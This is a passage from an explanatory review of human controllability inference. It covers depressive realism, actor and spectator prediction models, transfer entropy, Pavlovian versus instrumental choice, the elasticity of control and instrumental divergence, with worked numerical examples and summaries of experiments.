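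Pressing often should have a similar effect. Suppose a student who wants the light on presses on 36 of 40 trials, and the light comes on in 27 of those and in 3 of the other 4. She has little evidence about what happens when she doesn't press. Her odds for control are 0.78 to 1, against 0.54 to 1 for the student who pressed half the time, so if she began 80% sure that she had control, she ends 76% sure. A student who presses every time, like the girl who always behaves well at dinner, never sees what happens otherwise. Her odds rise to 1.37 to 1, because a light that comes on so often is slightly easier to explain with two possible causes than with one.

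This explanation is limited because the odds concern whether there is any control, while Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control they had. A person could be fairly sure of a link that she thinks is weak. Lu et al. (2008) found that people's judgements of whether a link exists depend less on sample size, and more on causal power and how common the effect is, than a Bayesian model predicts if it has no prior about what causes are generally like. An illusion of control could therefore persist in people after enough trials to end it in the model.

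Estimation also does not explain the effect of money. A student who only counts presses and lights would judge her control to be the same whether she won or lost money. People may have a higher prior for control over good outcomes than over bad ones, which could explain the effect, but there would need to be separate evidence for that prior. Wanting the light might also affect judgements indirectly, by making people press more.

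### Depressive realism

In Alloy and Abramson's experiments, when students had no control, the mildly depressed ones rated their control closer to zero than the nondepressed ones did. This led to the claim, known as depressive realism, that depressed people judge their own control more accurately. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* notes that even the depressed students' ratings were not exactly zero.

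Rachel Msetfi and colleagues, in experiments published in 2005 and 2007, offered an explanation that makes the nondepressed students' judgements seem more reasonable. They found that the judgements of depressed and nondepressed participants differed when the gaps between trials were long, but not when they were short. During a gap, nobody presses the button and the light stays off. Someone who counts the gaps therefore has extra evidence that the light stays off when she does nothing, so pressing seems to have more effect.

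When the light comes on 75% of the time, it follows 15 of 20 presses and also appears in 15 of 20 trials without a press. If a student counts 20 empty moments between trials as further cases of not pressing, the light has come on in 15 of 40 such cases, or 37.5%, and ΔP rises from 0 to 0.375. When the light comes on 25% of the time, the same 20 moments raise ΔP only to 0.125. Counting the gaps therefore produces an illusion of control, and a larger one when the light is common. On this account, the depressed students were accurate because they paid less attention to the gaps, which happened to help in this task because the experimenters also left the gaps out of ΔP.

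Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, proposed another possible explanation, that depressed people press less often and so learn more about what happens when they don't press. When Blanco and colleagues told participants how often to press, the rate of pressing affected their judgements of control, but mood no longer did.

The effect also seems to depend on details of the task. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* tested groups of 46 and 60 students and found the effect only when participants chose between one option for pressing and another for not pressing.

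*Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012), the best summary of the older research, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants, covering many kinds of judgement besides control. Depressed and non-depressed people differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in the predicted direction. Both groups were biased towards optimism, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.29. The difference between the groups was 0.15 in studies with no objective standard to compare people's judgements against, and 0.03 in studies that had one. This weakens the evidence for depressive realism, because a claim about accuracy can't be tested without a standard.

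In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the light task in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, while students' symptoms predicted no particular bias.

According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, one of the original authors objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, which had the least robust findings. She added that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true" that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general. Her objection to the choice of experiment is fair, but the claim she defends is much narrower than the one that became famous.

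*Depressive realism and clinical depression* tested people with clinical depression rather than mildly depressed students, and found them consistently more negative than others. They sometimes looked more accurate when they had no control, but largely because they had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. Someone who always gives low estimates of control will be close to right when there is none.

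The evidence now suggests that people with and without depression tend to overestimate their control over frequent outcomes. Any difference between the groups is small and depends on the timing of trials and how often people press the button. Depressive realism is therefore much less of a problem for theories in which hopeless people begin with a low prior on control. A person with a low prior would be more accurate than others about a button that does nothing, but would underestimate their control over one that works.

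## Detecting control by predicting with and without one's actions

ΔP works well for a button and a light, where a person either presses or doesn't, but badly for driving. A driver is always doing something with her hands and has many options at any moment, and the car's next position depends partly on its current position and speed. A more general way to estimate control is to ask whether knowing one's action improves the prediction of the next state, given that one already knows the present state. A driver needs to take her own hand movements into account to predict where the car will be in two seconds. A passenger's prediction improves if he knows the driver's movements, but not if he knows only his own.

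Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* to introduce a model with two predictors that learn side by side. The actor model predicts the next state from the present state and the action, while the spectator model uses the present state alone. The actor model predicts better when the agent has control, but not otherwise.

### The update rules

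Let *s* be the present state, *a* the action and *s′* the next state. The actor model stores a probability for every next state after every combination of state and action. After each transition, it raises the probability of the state that occurred:

p(s′|s,a) ← p(s′|s,a) + α[1 − p(s′|s,a)].

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the prediction. The model multiplies the probabilities of the states that didn't occur by 1 − α, which keeps the total at 1. For example, if three possible next states each have probability ⅓ and α is 0.2, one observation raises the probability of the observed state to 0.47 and lowers the other two to 0.27. The spectator model uses the same rule but stores p(s′|s), which leaves out the action.

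The agent also keeps a running average, Ω, of how much more probability the actor model gave to what happened:

Ω ← Ω + α_Ω[p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s) − Ω].

The difference between the two probabilities equals the spectator's prediction error minus the actor's. Finally, the agent converts Ω into an estimate of controllability between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Ω − θ))).

Here θ is the threshold above which Ω counts as evidence of control, and β sets how sharply the estimate changes around θ. The agent's prediction is a mixture of the actor model, with weight ω, and the spectator model, with weight 1 − ω.

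In Room A, each of two buttons always leads to its own outcome, and an agent presses them at random. Once the agent has learned the room, the actor model gives the observed outcome a probability of 1 and the spectator model gives it 0.5. If Ω starts at 0 and α_Ω is 0.1, Ω reaches 0.33 after ten presses. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 10, ω is then 0.78, so the agent relies mostly on the actor model. With a threshold of 0.4, ω is 0.32 after the same ten presses, and the agent relies mostly on the spectator model.

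### Probability or information

The same calculation works for the other rooms, if the agent knows the room and presses at random.

| Room | Spectator | Actor | Gap in probability | Gap in information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

The last column is the transfer entropy, the amount by which knowing the action reduces the entropy of the next state when one already knows the present state:

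TE = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,A).

In Room A, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy if the action is unknown and none if it is known. In Room C, it has 2 bits if the action is unknown and 1 bit if it is known. The transfer entropy is 1 bit in both rooms because knowing the action doubles the probability of the observed outcome, and a doubling always counts as 1 bit. The probability gap, however, is twice as large in Room A as in Room C. Both measures are zero in Room B, where the action gives no control.

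The choice of measure therefore determines whether noise that the agent can't remove counts against control. Transfer entropy does not count it. Ligneul and colleagues present Ω as an approximation of transfer entropy, but Ω averages differences in probability, so it would be lower for Room C than for Room A.

Like mutual information, both measures fall to 0 if the agent always takes the same action. Causal support moved the other way in the light task, where a student who pressed on every trial became slightly more confident that she had control. If the girl who always behaves well at dinner kept only a running Ω, it would drift towards zero both at her friend's table and at her parents', where her behaviour does earn the dessert.

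### A task without rewards

In the experiments, people saw a circle, square or triangle and chose one of two colours, and then another shape appeared. Under two of the four hidden rules, the colour determined the next shape, and under the other two, the current shape determined it regardless of the colour. The rules were slightly noisy and changed without warning. After every six or seven choices, participants made two predictions, such as which shape would follow a circle if they chose blue and which would follow if they chose yellow. Someone who gives two different answers presumably believes that the colour affects the next shape.

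This design avoids two problems with earlier studies. In the casino experiment, the low-control rooms were also the unpredictable ones, whereas here the uncontrollable rules are as predictable as the controllable ones. Choosing one colour over another also earns no points, so a person's success rate can't be mistaken for control.

The actor model could do this task alone, eventually learning that a triangle follows a circle after blue and also after yellow. But it has to learn this separately for each colour. The spectator model learns it once, which helps when the rules keep changing. Ligneul and colleagues found that the combined model explained people's predictions better than the actor model alone. Among 50 participants, it correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether the two answers would differ, against 66.5% for the actor model. It also outperformed two models that estimated control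 only from the actor model's probabilities, one using how uncertain they were and the other using how much they differed between actions.

The combined model's advantage is modest, at under six percentage points, and the model has six adjustable parameters to the actor model's two, although the comparison penalised the extra ones. Response times provide separate evidence. People slowed down after transitions that the actor model predicted badly and after those that the spectator model predicted badly, and each effect held when the researchers accounted for the other. Someone who used only an actor model would have no reason to slow down after the spectator model's errors.

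Seeing the same shape twice in a row was also a strong hint of control, because only one of the four rules, a controllable one, allowed it. Participants gave different answers 82% of the time under that rule and 76% under the other controllable rule. Ligneul and colleagues built knowledge of this hint into their models, but its presence means that people were not estimating control from the running comparison alone.

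A further 32 people did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, rose with the actor's errors but not clearly with the spectator's. In Maier and Seligman's revised account of helplessness, the medial prefrontal cortex also detects control. But the two kinds of error tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Only the prefrontal result consistently passed the stricter checks.

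### Shocks before the task

Ligneul and colleagues then tested whether a loss of control shifts people towards the spectator model. Of 54 participants, half could learn which of six keys would prevent a mild electric shock after each cue. The other half were their yoked partners. Everyone then did the shapes and colours task, without shocks.

The people who had been unable to prevent the shocks had a higher threshold θ, by about 1.1 standard deviations, so they needed more evidence before relying on the actor model. This works much like a low prior on control, and their higher threshold carried over to a task with nothing unpleasant in it. On the simplest measure, these participants also gave the same answer to both questions more often, but the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045).

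The two groups' accuracy was similar, at 61% and 65%, which is evidence against the explanation that stress impairs performance on cognitive tasks in general. Ligneul considered this explanation, according to the Champalimaud Foundation (2022), the Lisbon institute where he worked. Guessing would also have had the opposite effect to the one observed, because someone who guesses among three shapes gives two different answers two-thirds of the time and so appears to believe in control.

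The experiment had no group like the third rat, which received no shocks. So either the uncontrollable shocks lowered people's estimates of control, or learning to prevent shocks raised them, as Maier and Seligman's revised account would suggest. More anxious participants relied more on the spectator model after uncontrollable shocks (r = −0.46) but not after preventable ones. This weakly suggests that the uncontrollable shocks had some effect of their own, but each group had only 27 people.

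### Children and the two pilots

Raab and colleagues turned the task into a game for 90 people aged 8 to 25. Players chose between coloured planes flying among three islands. One pilot followed a fixed route, while the other's destination depended on the plane's colour. Players learned both pilots' rules beforehand, but had to work out which pilot was flying.

Some choices could not help them do this. From the lighthouse, for example, both pilots flew the pink plane to the palm tree, so players who chose it learned nothing about who was flying. Players could learn something by choosing the green plane, because the route pilot flew it to the palm tree and the colour pilot flew it to the volcano.

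The model that best explained an estimated 80% of players still compares an actor with a spectator, but it starts with the two pilots' rules and uses the flights only to decide which applies, instead of learning the probabilities from experience. A version that does learn them, which is closer to the model that fitted best in the original task, was the best fit for only two players. People who know what control and its absence would look like seem to test one hypothesis against the other instead of building both models from scratch.

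Accuracy improved with age, and younger players were more likely to fit the spectator model. Children chose the informative plane at a rate close to chance, which may be sensible for them. In simulations, always choosing the informative plane helped only the model that already knew the rules. The other models did better with random choices, which gave them a wider range of transitions. Among real players, accuracy rose with age only in the half who chose the informative plane more often.

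Better working memory accounted for a small part of the improvement with age, but the researchers caution against reading much into this because they tested each person only once. The link to memory complicates the use of the task with patients. *Study protocol for the MIND-PD study* describes a trial of mindfulness-based therapy for people with Parkinson's disease that includes a version of the task to measure whether patients lean towards the actor or the spectator model. A patient could lean towards the spectator model because it has fewer probabilities to remember, without having any particular belief about control.

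Players of all ages judged more accurately when the colour pilot was flying. Informative choices improved their accuracy more when the route pilot was flying, as if they needed stronger evidence to accept that their choices made no difference. Both results fit a prior that favours control.

### When someone else may be in control

A person's actions can correlate with an outcome that somebody else determines. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, had 103 people play a game with a computer program that they thought was another participant. Both players chose between two options and then won or lost together. Only one player's choice counted, and which player that was changed without notice every 20 to 30 rounds. Every few rounds, participants said who had caused the outcome.

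The researchers' model weighs two explanations of each outcome, that the player caused it and that the other did:

P(self) = L_self π_self / (L_self π_self + L_other π_other).

L is how likely the outcome would be if a given person were in control, given what that person chose, and π is the prior probability that the person is in control. For example, a woman has learned that the left option pays 80% of the time when she is in control. She takes it and wins. If the other player picked an option that pays only 20% of the time when he is in control, her estimate that she was in control rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If his option also pays 80% of the time, the win gives her no evidence about who caused it.

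Participants used both sources of evidence. They were more likely to claim control when their own choices had recently correlated with the outcomes, and less likely when the other player's had. But they named the right person only 59.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

They also claimed control more often after wins than after losses, just as the students in the light task overestimated their control more when they were winning money. To reproduce this, Kim and colleagues' model needs one parameter that gives extra weight to a player's own evidence after a win and another that reduces that weight after a loss. These parameters describe the bias but don't explain it. People with a stronger bias after wins more often claimed control they didn't have (r = 0.39), but they also chose better in the later part of the blocks in which they were in control (r = 0.26).

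*Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021) studied control over other people's generosity. The 48 participants received a series of offers to share $20 and could accept or reject each one. With one team of partners, rejecting an offer raised the next one by $0, $1 or $2, and accepting it lowered the next by one of the same amounts. With the other team, offers varied at random around $5 whatever the participant did. Both teams were really a computer program, and participants weren't told how it set the offers.

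People learned to raise offers from the team they could influence to an average of $5.90, compared with $4.80 from the random team. Afterwards, they rated their control at 65.9 out of 100 for the first team and 43.7 for the random team, over which they had none. Na and colleagues also used people's choices to estimate how much each person expected a rejection to raise the next offer. The average was $1.33 with the team they could influence and $0.98 with the random team. An online study of 1,342 people produced almost the same estimates, $1.34 and $0.90, but a lower control rating for the random team, 25.6.

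These estimates depend on the model. People may reject $3 out of anger or to get a better offer, and only the model's term for unfairness distinguishes these motives. Still, models in which people looked ahead to later offers explained the choices better than one in which they didn't, even with the random team.

The random offers may have encouraged this mistake. After an offer of $3, the next one averaged about $5 whether the person accepted or not. Because people mostly reject low offers and accept high ones, offers tended to rise after a rejection and fall after an acceptance, as they would if rejecting an offer raised the next one. An actor model and a spectator model would avoid this error if both took the current offer into account, since both would then predict about $5.

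### Prediction or causation

Ligneul and colleagues object to measuring control by the mutual information between actions and outcomes, as earlier research on helplessness did. A weather forecaster's statements share a lot of information with the rain that follows because both depend on the earlier weather, but she doesn't make it rain. Transfer entropy deals with this case by taking the previous state into account. The forecast adds little for someone who already knows the earlier weather, so the forecaster has almost no control by this measure. Ligneul and colleagues therefore treat positive transfer entropy as a sign that actions cause changes in the environment.

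This reasoning works only if the state includes whatever influences both the action and the outcome. For example, a man's knee might ache when the air pressure drops, and he then brings in his washing. He doesn't connect his knee with the weather, so the only state he tracks is whether it is raining now. If the pressure drops on half of the dry days and rain always follows, then on a dry day the spectator model gives rain a probability of 0.5, while the actor model, which also uses whether he brought in the washing, predicts the weather perfectly. The gap is 0.5 in probability and 1 bit in transfer entropy, the same as in Room A, even though he has no control over the rain.

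The actor model still helps him forecast, because rain is more likely once he has brought in the washing. It would mislead him only if he used it to decide what to do, and left the washing out to keep the rain away. Control therefore has to mean causation, and better prediction is evidence of control only under certain conditions.

He could discover his mistake by adding the ache to the state, because the spectator model would then predict the rain just as well. He could also toss a coin to decide whether to do the washing, which would break the link between the washing and the air pressure. Aeon's *Causal understanding is not a point of view* describes a similar test, in which the rooster stays quiet and the sun still comes up. The random choices that Raab and colleagues saw in children also help, because someone who acts at random can't be responding to a hidden cause.

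Kim and colleagues applied Granger causality, a test that transfer entropy generalizes, to their own brain scans. They found that activity in the temporoparietal junction helped to predict later activity in the striatum, but they similarly caution that this doesn't establish how one region affects the other.

The problem barely affects the experiment with shapes and colours. A program generated each shape from the previous shape or the chosen colour, plus random noise, so participants could not sense what was coming and choose accordingly. A passenger in a car, however, can see a bend coming. If he leans into each one just before the car turns, and keeps track only of the car's present position and speed, his leaning will seem to steer the car.

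## Using an estimate of control to allocate effort and resources

An estimate of control helps people decide whether to act at all, how long to think first, how much effort or money to commit, and what to conclude when they fail. Some errors in the estimate are worse than others. A driver who wrongly thinks her steering wheel does nothing is in much more danger than a passenger who wastes a little energy leaning because he thinks it steers the car. These uses give control instrumental value, so even an agent that cared only about money would have reason to seek it. Showing that people value control for its own sake therefore requires evidence that they want more of it than these uses explain.

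### When thinking is worth the trouble

Suppose a woman can press one of two buttons for a chance at €10. She can press at random, or spend a minute working out which button is better. If the better button always wins and the other never does, working it out raises her chance from 50% to 100%, which is worth €5. If the better button wins 55% of the time and the other 45%, working it out is worth only 50 cents. If she values her minute at €1, she should work it out only in the first case.

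Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, built this reasoning into a model of a planner with limited computing resources. The less control an agent believes it has, the less it can gain by choosing one strategy over another, so the less mental effort it should put into choosing. When the model believed it had little control, it behaved like patients with major depression in an earlier study, who were less likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded or to avoid one that had led to a loss. The patients may have been sensibly saving effort because they believed they had little control, but anhedonia could produce the same behaviour.

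### A simple and a flexible predictor of reward

Newborn chicks struggle to learn to walk away from a cup of food that is rigged to retreat as they approach and come closer as they back off. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, explain such mistakes with two predictors of reward. The simple one, called Pavlovian, learns how often each cue comes with a reward, whatever the agent does, and prompts the agent to act when a cue predicts reward. The flexible one, called instrumental, learns a separate chance of reward for each action. The two predictors resemble the spectator and actor models, but they predict rewards instead of next states.

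Like the actor model, the flexible predictor needs more data. Suppose a cue appears eight times and a learner presses a key on four of them. The simple predictor averages all eight results, while the flexible one has only four for each action, so a lucky run misleads it more easily. Statisticians call this kind of error variance. But if pressing cuts the chance of reward from 75% to 25%, the simple predictor will estimate it at about 50% for both actions, no matter how long she practises. This error is bias. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias.

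| Average squared error | Simple predictor | Flexible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No control (50% either way), 8 trials | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| No control, 80 trials | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Control (75% or 25%), 8 trials | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Control, 80 trials | 0.065 | 0.005 |

The flexible predictor does better than the simple one when there is control and worse when there is none. Practice makes this disadvantage negligible but does not reduce the simple predictor's bias.

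The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so the model keeps a running probability, *w*, that rewards are uncontrollable. It raises *w* when the simple predictor gave the latest result a higher probability, and lowers it when the flexible one did. Suppose *w* is 0.5, the simple predictor puts the chance of reward at 50%, and the flexible one puts it at 75% after a press. If the agent presses and gets a reward, *w* falls to 0.4. If it gets nothing, *w* rises to 0.67. The value of an action is then

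V = w × V_simple + (1 − w) × V_flexible.

V_flexible is the flexible predictor's estimate for that action. V_simple is the simple predictor's estimate for pressing, and zero for not pressing.

Suppose the agent has learned that, for a certain cue, pressing is rewarded 25% of the time and waiting 75%, while the simple predictor's average is 50%. Pressing is then worth 0.5*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*), and waiting is worth 0.75(1 − *w*). Once *w* passes 0.5, the agent will tend to press, even though its flexible predictor correctly gives waiting the higher value.

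Dorfman and Gershman tested the model online with three coloured squares. Pressing the space bar was rewarded 75% of the time for one square, and not pressing was rewarded 75% of the time for another. For the third, a decoy, pressing was rewarded 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition. People are generally better at pressing to get a reward than at holding back to get one. The difference in accuracy between the first two squares, called the "Go bias", measures how strongly the simple predictor influences their choices.

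In the first experiment, each of 185 people saw one version of the decoy, and in the second, 129 people saw both versions in separate blocks. The Go bias was larger with the low-control decoy in both experiments, by 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. Since only the decoy changed, people seem to have applied a general estimate of control to the other two squares. A habit of pressing can't explain the result, because the high-control decoy would have encouraged that habit more.

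These effects are small, and both only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also excluded about 30% of their recruits, including anyone who got fewer than 30% of trials right in any condition. That rule would exclude people who pressed on nearly every trial, who have the strongest Go bias.

### Effort that may not pay

Effort, like learning, is worth more when actions affect outcomes. Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, in which 61 students did mental arithmetic. On each trial, students were offered an easy or hard sum for 40 or 50 points, which they could accept or reject in favor of a trivial one for 30. A correct answer to an accepted sum earned its points 80% of the time in "controllable" blocks and 20% of the time in "uncontrollable" ones. The trivial sum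 earned its points 20% of the time in both. Bonus points that didn't depend on performance kept the average reward about the same in both kinds of block.

The odds that a student accepted a sum were about 2.2 times higher in controllable blocks, but a student who cared only about points would also have accepted more sums there. If she always answered correctly, a 40-point sum would be worth an average of 32 points in a controllable block and 8 in an uncontrollable one, compared with 6 for the trivial sum. If she got a quarter of the harder sums wrong, a 40-point sum in an uncontrollable block would be worth no more than the trivial one.

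Students also decided faster in controllable blocks, although Lieder and colleagues' reasoning implies that they should have thought harder there. Li and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. In controllable blocks, students seemed to need slightly more evidence but to gather it faster, perhaps because the advantage of accepting was much clearer.

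When rewards were plentiful, students with more depressive symptoms cut back their effort more in uncontrollable blocks, while those with fewer symptoms kept accepting sums. Li and colleagues suggest that depression may impair people's ability to match effort to the situation. However, extra effort earned almost nothing in these blocks, so the students who cut back lost little. The finding also comes from a three-way interaction in a small sample (p = 0.020), and neither depression nor anxiety predicted overall willingness to make an effort.

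### Elasticity: whether spending more buys more control

People can sometimes gain more control by investing more effort or money. A cyclist can shorten her commute by pedalling harder, while a bus passenger who has paid the fare can only choose a route. *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2025) defines control as elastic when it depends on the resources someone invests. Formally, elasticity is the mutual information between controllability and the most that the agent is able and willing to invest. If a restaurant serves every customer the same set lunch, a diner's budget provides no information about her control over the meal, so the elasticity is zero.

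Two mistakes can make people try too hard. Someone who exercises to grow taller overestimates control. A chess expert who practises for days to beat a novice overestimates elasticity, since she already has all the control she needs.

In Solomyak and colleagues' game, players travelled across planets to reach a treasure worth 150 coins. They could walk for free, which got them to the treasure 20% of the time, or buy one, two or three tickets for 40, 60 or 80 coins for a chance to board a vehicle that went there. On each planet, one ticket gave some chance of boarding, and extra tickets might raise it. The expected values below are for three possible planets.

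| Planet | Chance of boarding with 1, 2 or 3 tickets | Walk | 1 ticket | 2 tickets | 3 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic control | 10%, 50%, 90% | 30 | 2 | 30 | **58** |
| Inelastic control | 90%, 90%, 90% | 30 | **98** | 78 | 58 |
| Low control | 10%, 10%, 10% | **30** | 2 | −18 | −38 |

Players had to work out which kind of planet they were on. In Solomyak and colleagues' model, players hold beliefs about the maximum control available and about whether the extra tickets are needed to get it, and each result changes only the beliefs it is relevant to. A simple learner could instead keep a separate record of successes and failures for each number of tickets.

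| Tickets bought | After boarding | After failing to board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More control is available, and extra tickets seem less necessary | Extra tickets seem more necessary |
| 2 | More control is available, and the third ticket seems less necessary | The third ticket seems more necessary |
| 3 | More control is available | Less control is available |

The two learners differ most after a result with three tickets. When three tickets fail, the simple learner switches to one or two, because those have not failed. The elasticity model infers that no number of tickets will work, and it chooses to walk. When three tickets succeed, the simple learner favors buying three again, but the success gives the elasticity model no evidence about whether one would have been enough.

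To see which learner players resembled, Solomyak and colleagues gave them three free tickets on their first five trips to each planet. They preregistered two studies, with 264 and 250 online players. In both, players who had failed with three tickets mostly walked afterward, and players who had succeeded did not avoid buying one or two tickets. On low-control planets, players bought tickets on 47% of trips, compared with 49% for the elasticity model and 63% for the simple learner. Players bought more extra tickets only where control was elastic.

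However, players who kept buying after failing with three tickets preferred to buy three again, which the model did not predict. Solomyak and colleagues added a parameter to account for this preference. One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, saw the need for this parameter as a sign that the model's update rules are improvised and not properly Bayesian.

The same reviewer agreed that people respond to elasticity but doubted that they have a special ability to infer it. Someone who sees each ticket as another chance to board would also give up after three tickets failed, just as someone who never saw heads in several coin tosses would suspect the coin was biased. The players had also taken 90 practice trips, with messages telling them what kind of planet they had been on, so the studies can't show that people track elasticity without being taught to.

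The evidence on mental health is weaker. Solomyak and colleagues looked for the combinations of model parameters and questionnaire scores that correlated most strongly with each other, and found a correlation of 0.33 in the pooled data. People who expected control to be elastic tended to have a higher combined questionnaire score, which rose with a weak sense of agency, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and social anxiety, and fell with depression. But as the reviewer pointed out, this expectation had almost no correlation with sense of agency alone (r = 0.03).

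Solomyak and colleagues replied that two sets of measures can be related even when no single pair of measures is. The expectation correlated with the difference between the sense-of-agency and depression scores (r = 0.17), but they had not corrected this result for the number of comparisons they could have made. The combined correlation was significant in both studies, so the two sets are probably related, but this doesn't show that people who overestimate elasticity feel less in control.

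### What people learn from failure

When a player fails to board with one ticket, she may have spent too little, or the planet may be uncontrollable. Outside such games, people may also fail because they performed badly or were unlucky. How people weigh these explanations matters, because someone who attributes every failure to luck has no reason to change what she does.

Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, gave 35 people 14 seconds to drive a small vehicle across a screen to a goal. Each arrow-key press moved the vehicle in the chosen direction or, some of the time, in a random one. The vehicle could take up to eight steps a second in "high influence" blocks, so fast pressing helped, but only four in "low influence" blocks. Players usually chose between a near goal and a far one that paid more, and lost 15p if they reached neither. They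 reached the far goal on 45% of attempts in high-influence blocks and 3% in low-influence blocks, and the near goal on 67% and 43%.

After the game, the players filled in a questionnaire that measured how much they thought their own actions, chance and powerful other people determined what happened to them. Players who put more weight on their own actions (a trait called internality) chose the far goal less often, with correlations of −0.50 in high-influence blocks and −0.55 in low-influence ones. They also learned faster from failure that the far goal was out of reach. In high-influence blocks they won more often but won less each time, so they didn't earn significantly more overall. Belief in chance did not predict how often people chose the far goal.

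People who believe in their own influence might attempt less because they take a failure as evidence of what they can't do, whereas people who blame bad luck have reason to try again. Mancinelli and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the players did not explain their individual failures. Winning or losing could also have influenced their answers to the questionnaire. With 35 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more, so it may have missed a modest effect of belief in chance.

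### Choices that save no effort

If people valued control for its own sake, having a choice might make hard work more attractive even when the choice didn't make the work easier. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, tested this in four experiments with 33 to 36 students each. Players charged a "blaster" by pressing a key 11 to 20 times for an easy blaster and 21 to 30 for a hard one, then fired it at aliens. They rated how much they liked each blaster before and after the game.

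In the first experiment, players had no choice of blaster. Their average rating of the easy blasters rose from 4.1 to 5.3 out of 7, while that of the hard ones fell from 4.7 to 2.8. In the second, players sometimes chose between two easy blasters, so their choice did not affect how much effort they needed. This illusory choice did not improve their ratings or their performance. It also had no effect in the third experiment, which had both easy and hard blasters but never let players choose between the two kinds.

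The fourth experiment added a real choice between an easy blaster and a hard one. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues conclude that real control improved performance, and that illusory choices also became motivating once players associated them with real ones. Players still didn't come to like the blasters from choice trials more than those from trials without a choice.

These results give little support to the idea that choice makes effort attractive in itself, but the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Players succeeded on at least 94% of trials in every condition of the first three experiments, so choice could hardly improve their performance. They also could not give anything up to get a choice, or decline one, and people may enjoy choosing a blaster without liking the blaster any better.

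## Instrumental divergence: how different the results of one's actions are

In *Agency and goal-directed choice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Mimi Liljeholm argues that having several actions to choose from gives a person no flexibility if they all have the same result. Someone with ten actions that all lead to the same place can't get anything she couldn't get with one. Flexibility depends on how much the results of the actions differ, which Liljeholm measures with instrumental divergence.

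### The formula and the four rooms

Instrumental divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the outcome distributions of the available actions. For *n* actions with equal weights, it is

ID = (1/n) Σₐ Σₒ P(o|a) log₂ [P(o|a) / P\*(o)],

where P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and P\*(o) is the average of that probability over all the actions. The formula compares each action's outcomes with those of the average action. If every action has the same outcomes, each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the divergence.

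In Room A, the first button always leads to outcome 1, while the probability of that outcome averaged across the buttons is one half. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same calculation for the second button gives 1, so the divergence is 1 bit.

| Room | Logarithm for each button | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1 bit |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| C | 1, 1 | 1 bit |
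| D | 0.585, 0.585, 1.585 | 0.92 bits |

These numbers equal the mutual information between button and outcome for an agent that presses every button equally often. But divergence does not depend on what the agent actually does. The woman who lays her coin heads up every time still has 1 bit of divergence, because she could have laid it tails up.

Room D scores slightly less than Room A because two of its buttons do the same thing. Taping over one of them would raise the score to 1 bit without giving the agent any new ability. Empowerment avoids this problem by weighting the actions to give the most information, instead of weighting them equally.

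### Agency and reward

Liljeholm proposes divergence as an index of agency, by which she means an organism's ability to change the world in different ways. She argues that a reward contingency, the ΔP of getting a reward, can't be that index because it depends on what the agent currently wants.

Adapting her example, suppose a woman has two levers, one that always delivers food and one that always delivers water. She is equally hungry and thirsty, so either lever brings a reward, and the contingency between pulling a particular lever and getting a reward is zero. It would also be zero for a second pair of levers that each deliver food or water at even odds. But after a large meal with nothing to drink, she wants only water. With the first pair she can always get it, and the contingency for the water lever is now 1. With the second pair she gets it half the time, whichever lever she pulls.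 The divergence is 1 bit for the first pair and 0 for the second, both before and after the meal.

The argument is weaker against ΔP in general, which can be calculated for any outcome, including a green light that nobody particularly wants. Divergence still has the advantage of covering several actions and outcomes at once. It also has no sign, so a button that turns a light off counts as much as one that turns it on. Divergence is very small for weak contingencies. For example, the earlier button and light, with a ΔP of 0.15, have a divergence of only 0.02 bits.

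### The gambling rooms

*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) tested whether people value flexible control in itself. Twenty-four students played four slot machines in the rooms of an imaginary casino. The machines paid out blue, green and red tokens, each colour worth a certain amount of pretend money. If flexible control is valuable in itself, people should prefer rooms with high divergence even when those rooms pay no more.

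Two of the machines gave green tokens 70% of the time, the other two gave blue tokens 70% of the time, and all four gave red tokens the remaining 30%. Students practised until they could estimate these chances to within 20 percentage points. At the start of each of 36 blocks, they chose between two rooms with two machines each and had to play in the chosen room for six turns. A room with two identical machines had zero divergence, while a room with one of each type had 0.7 bits.

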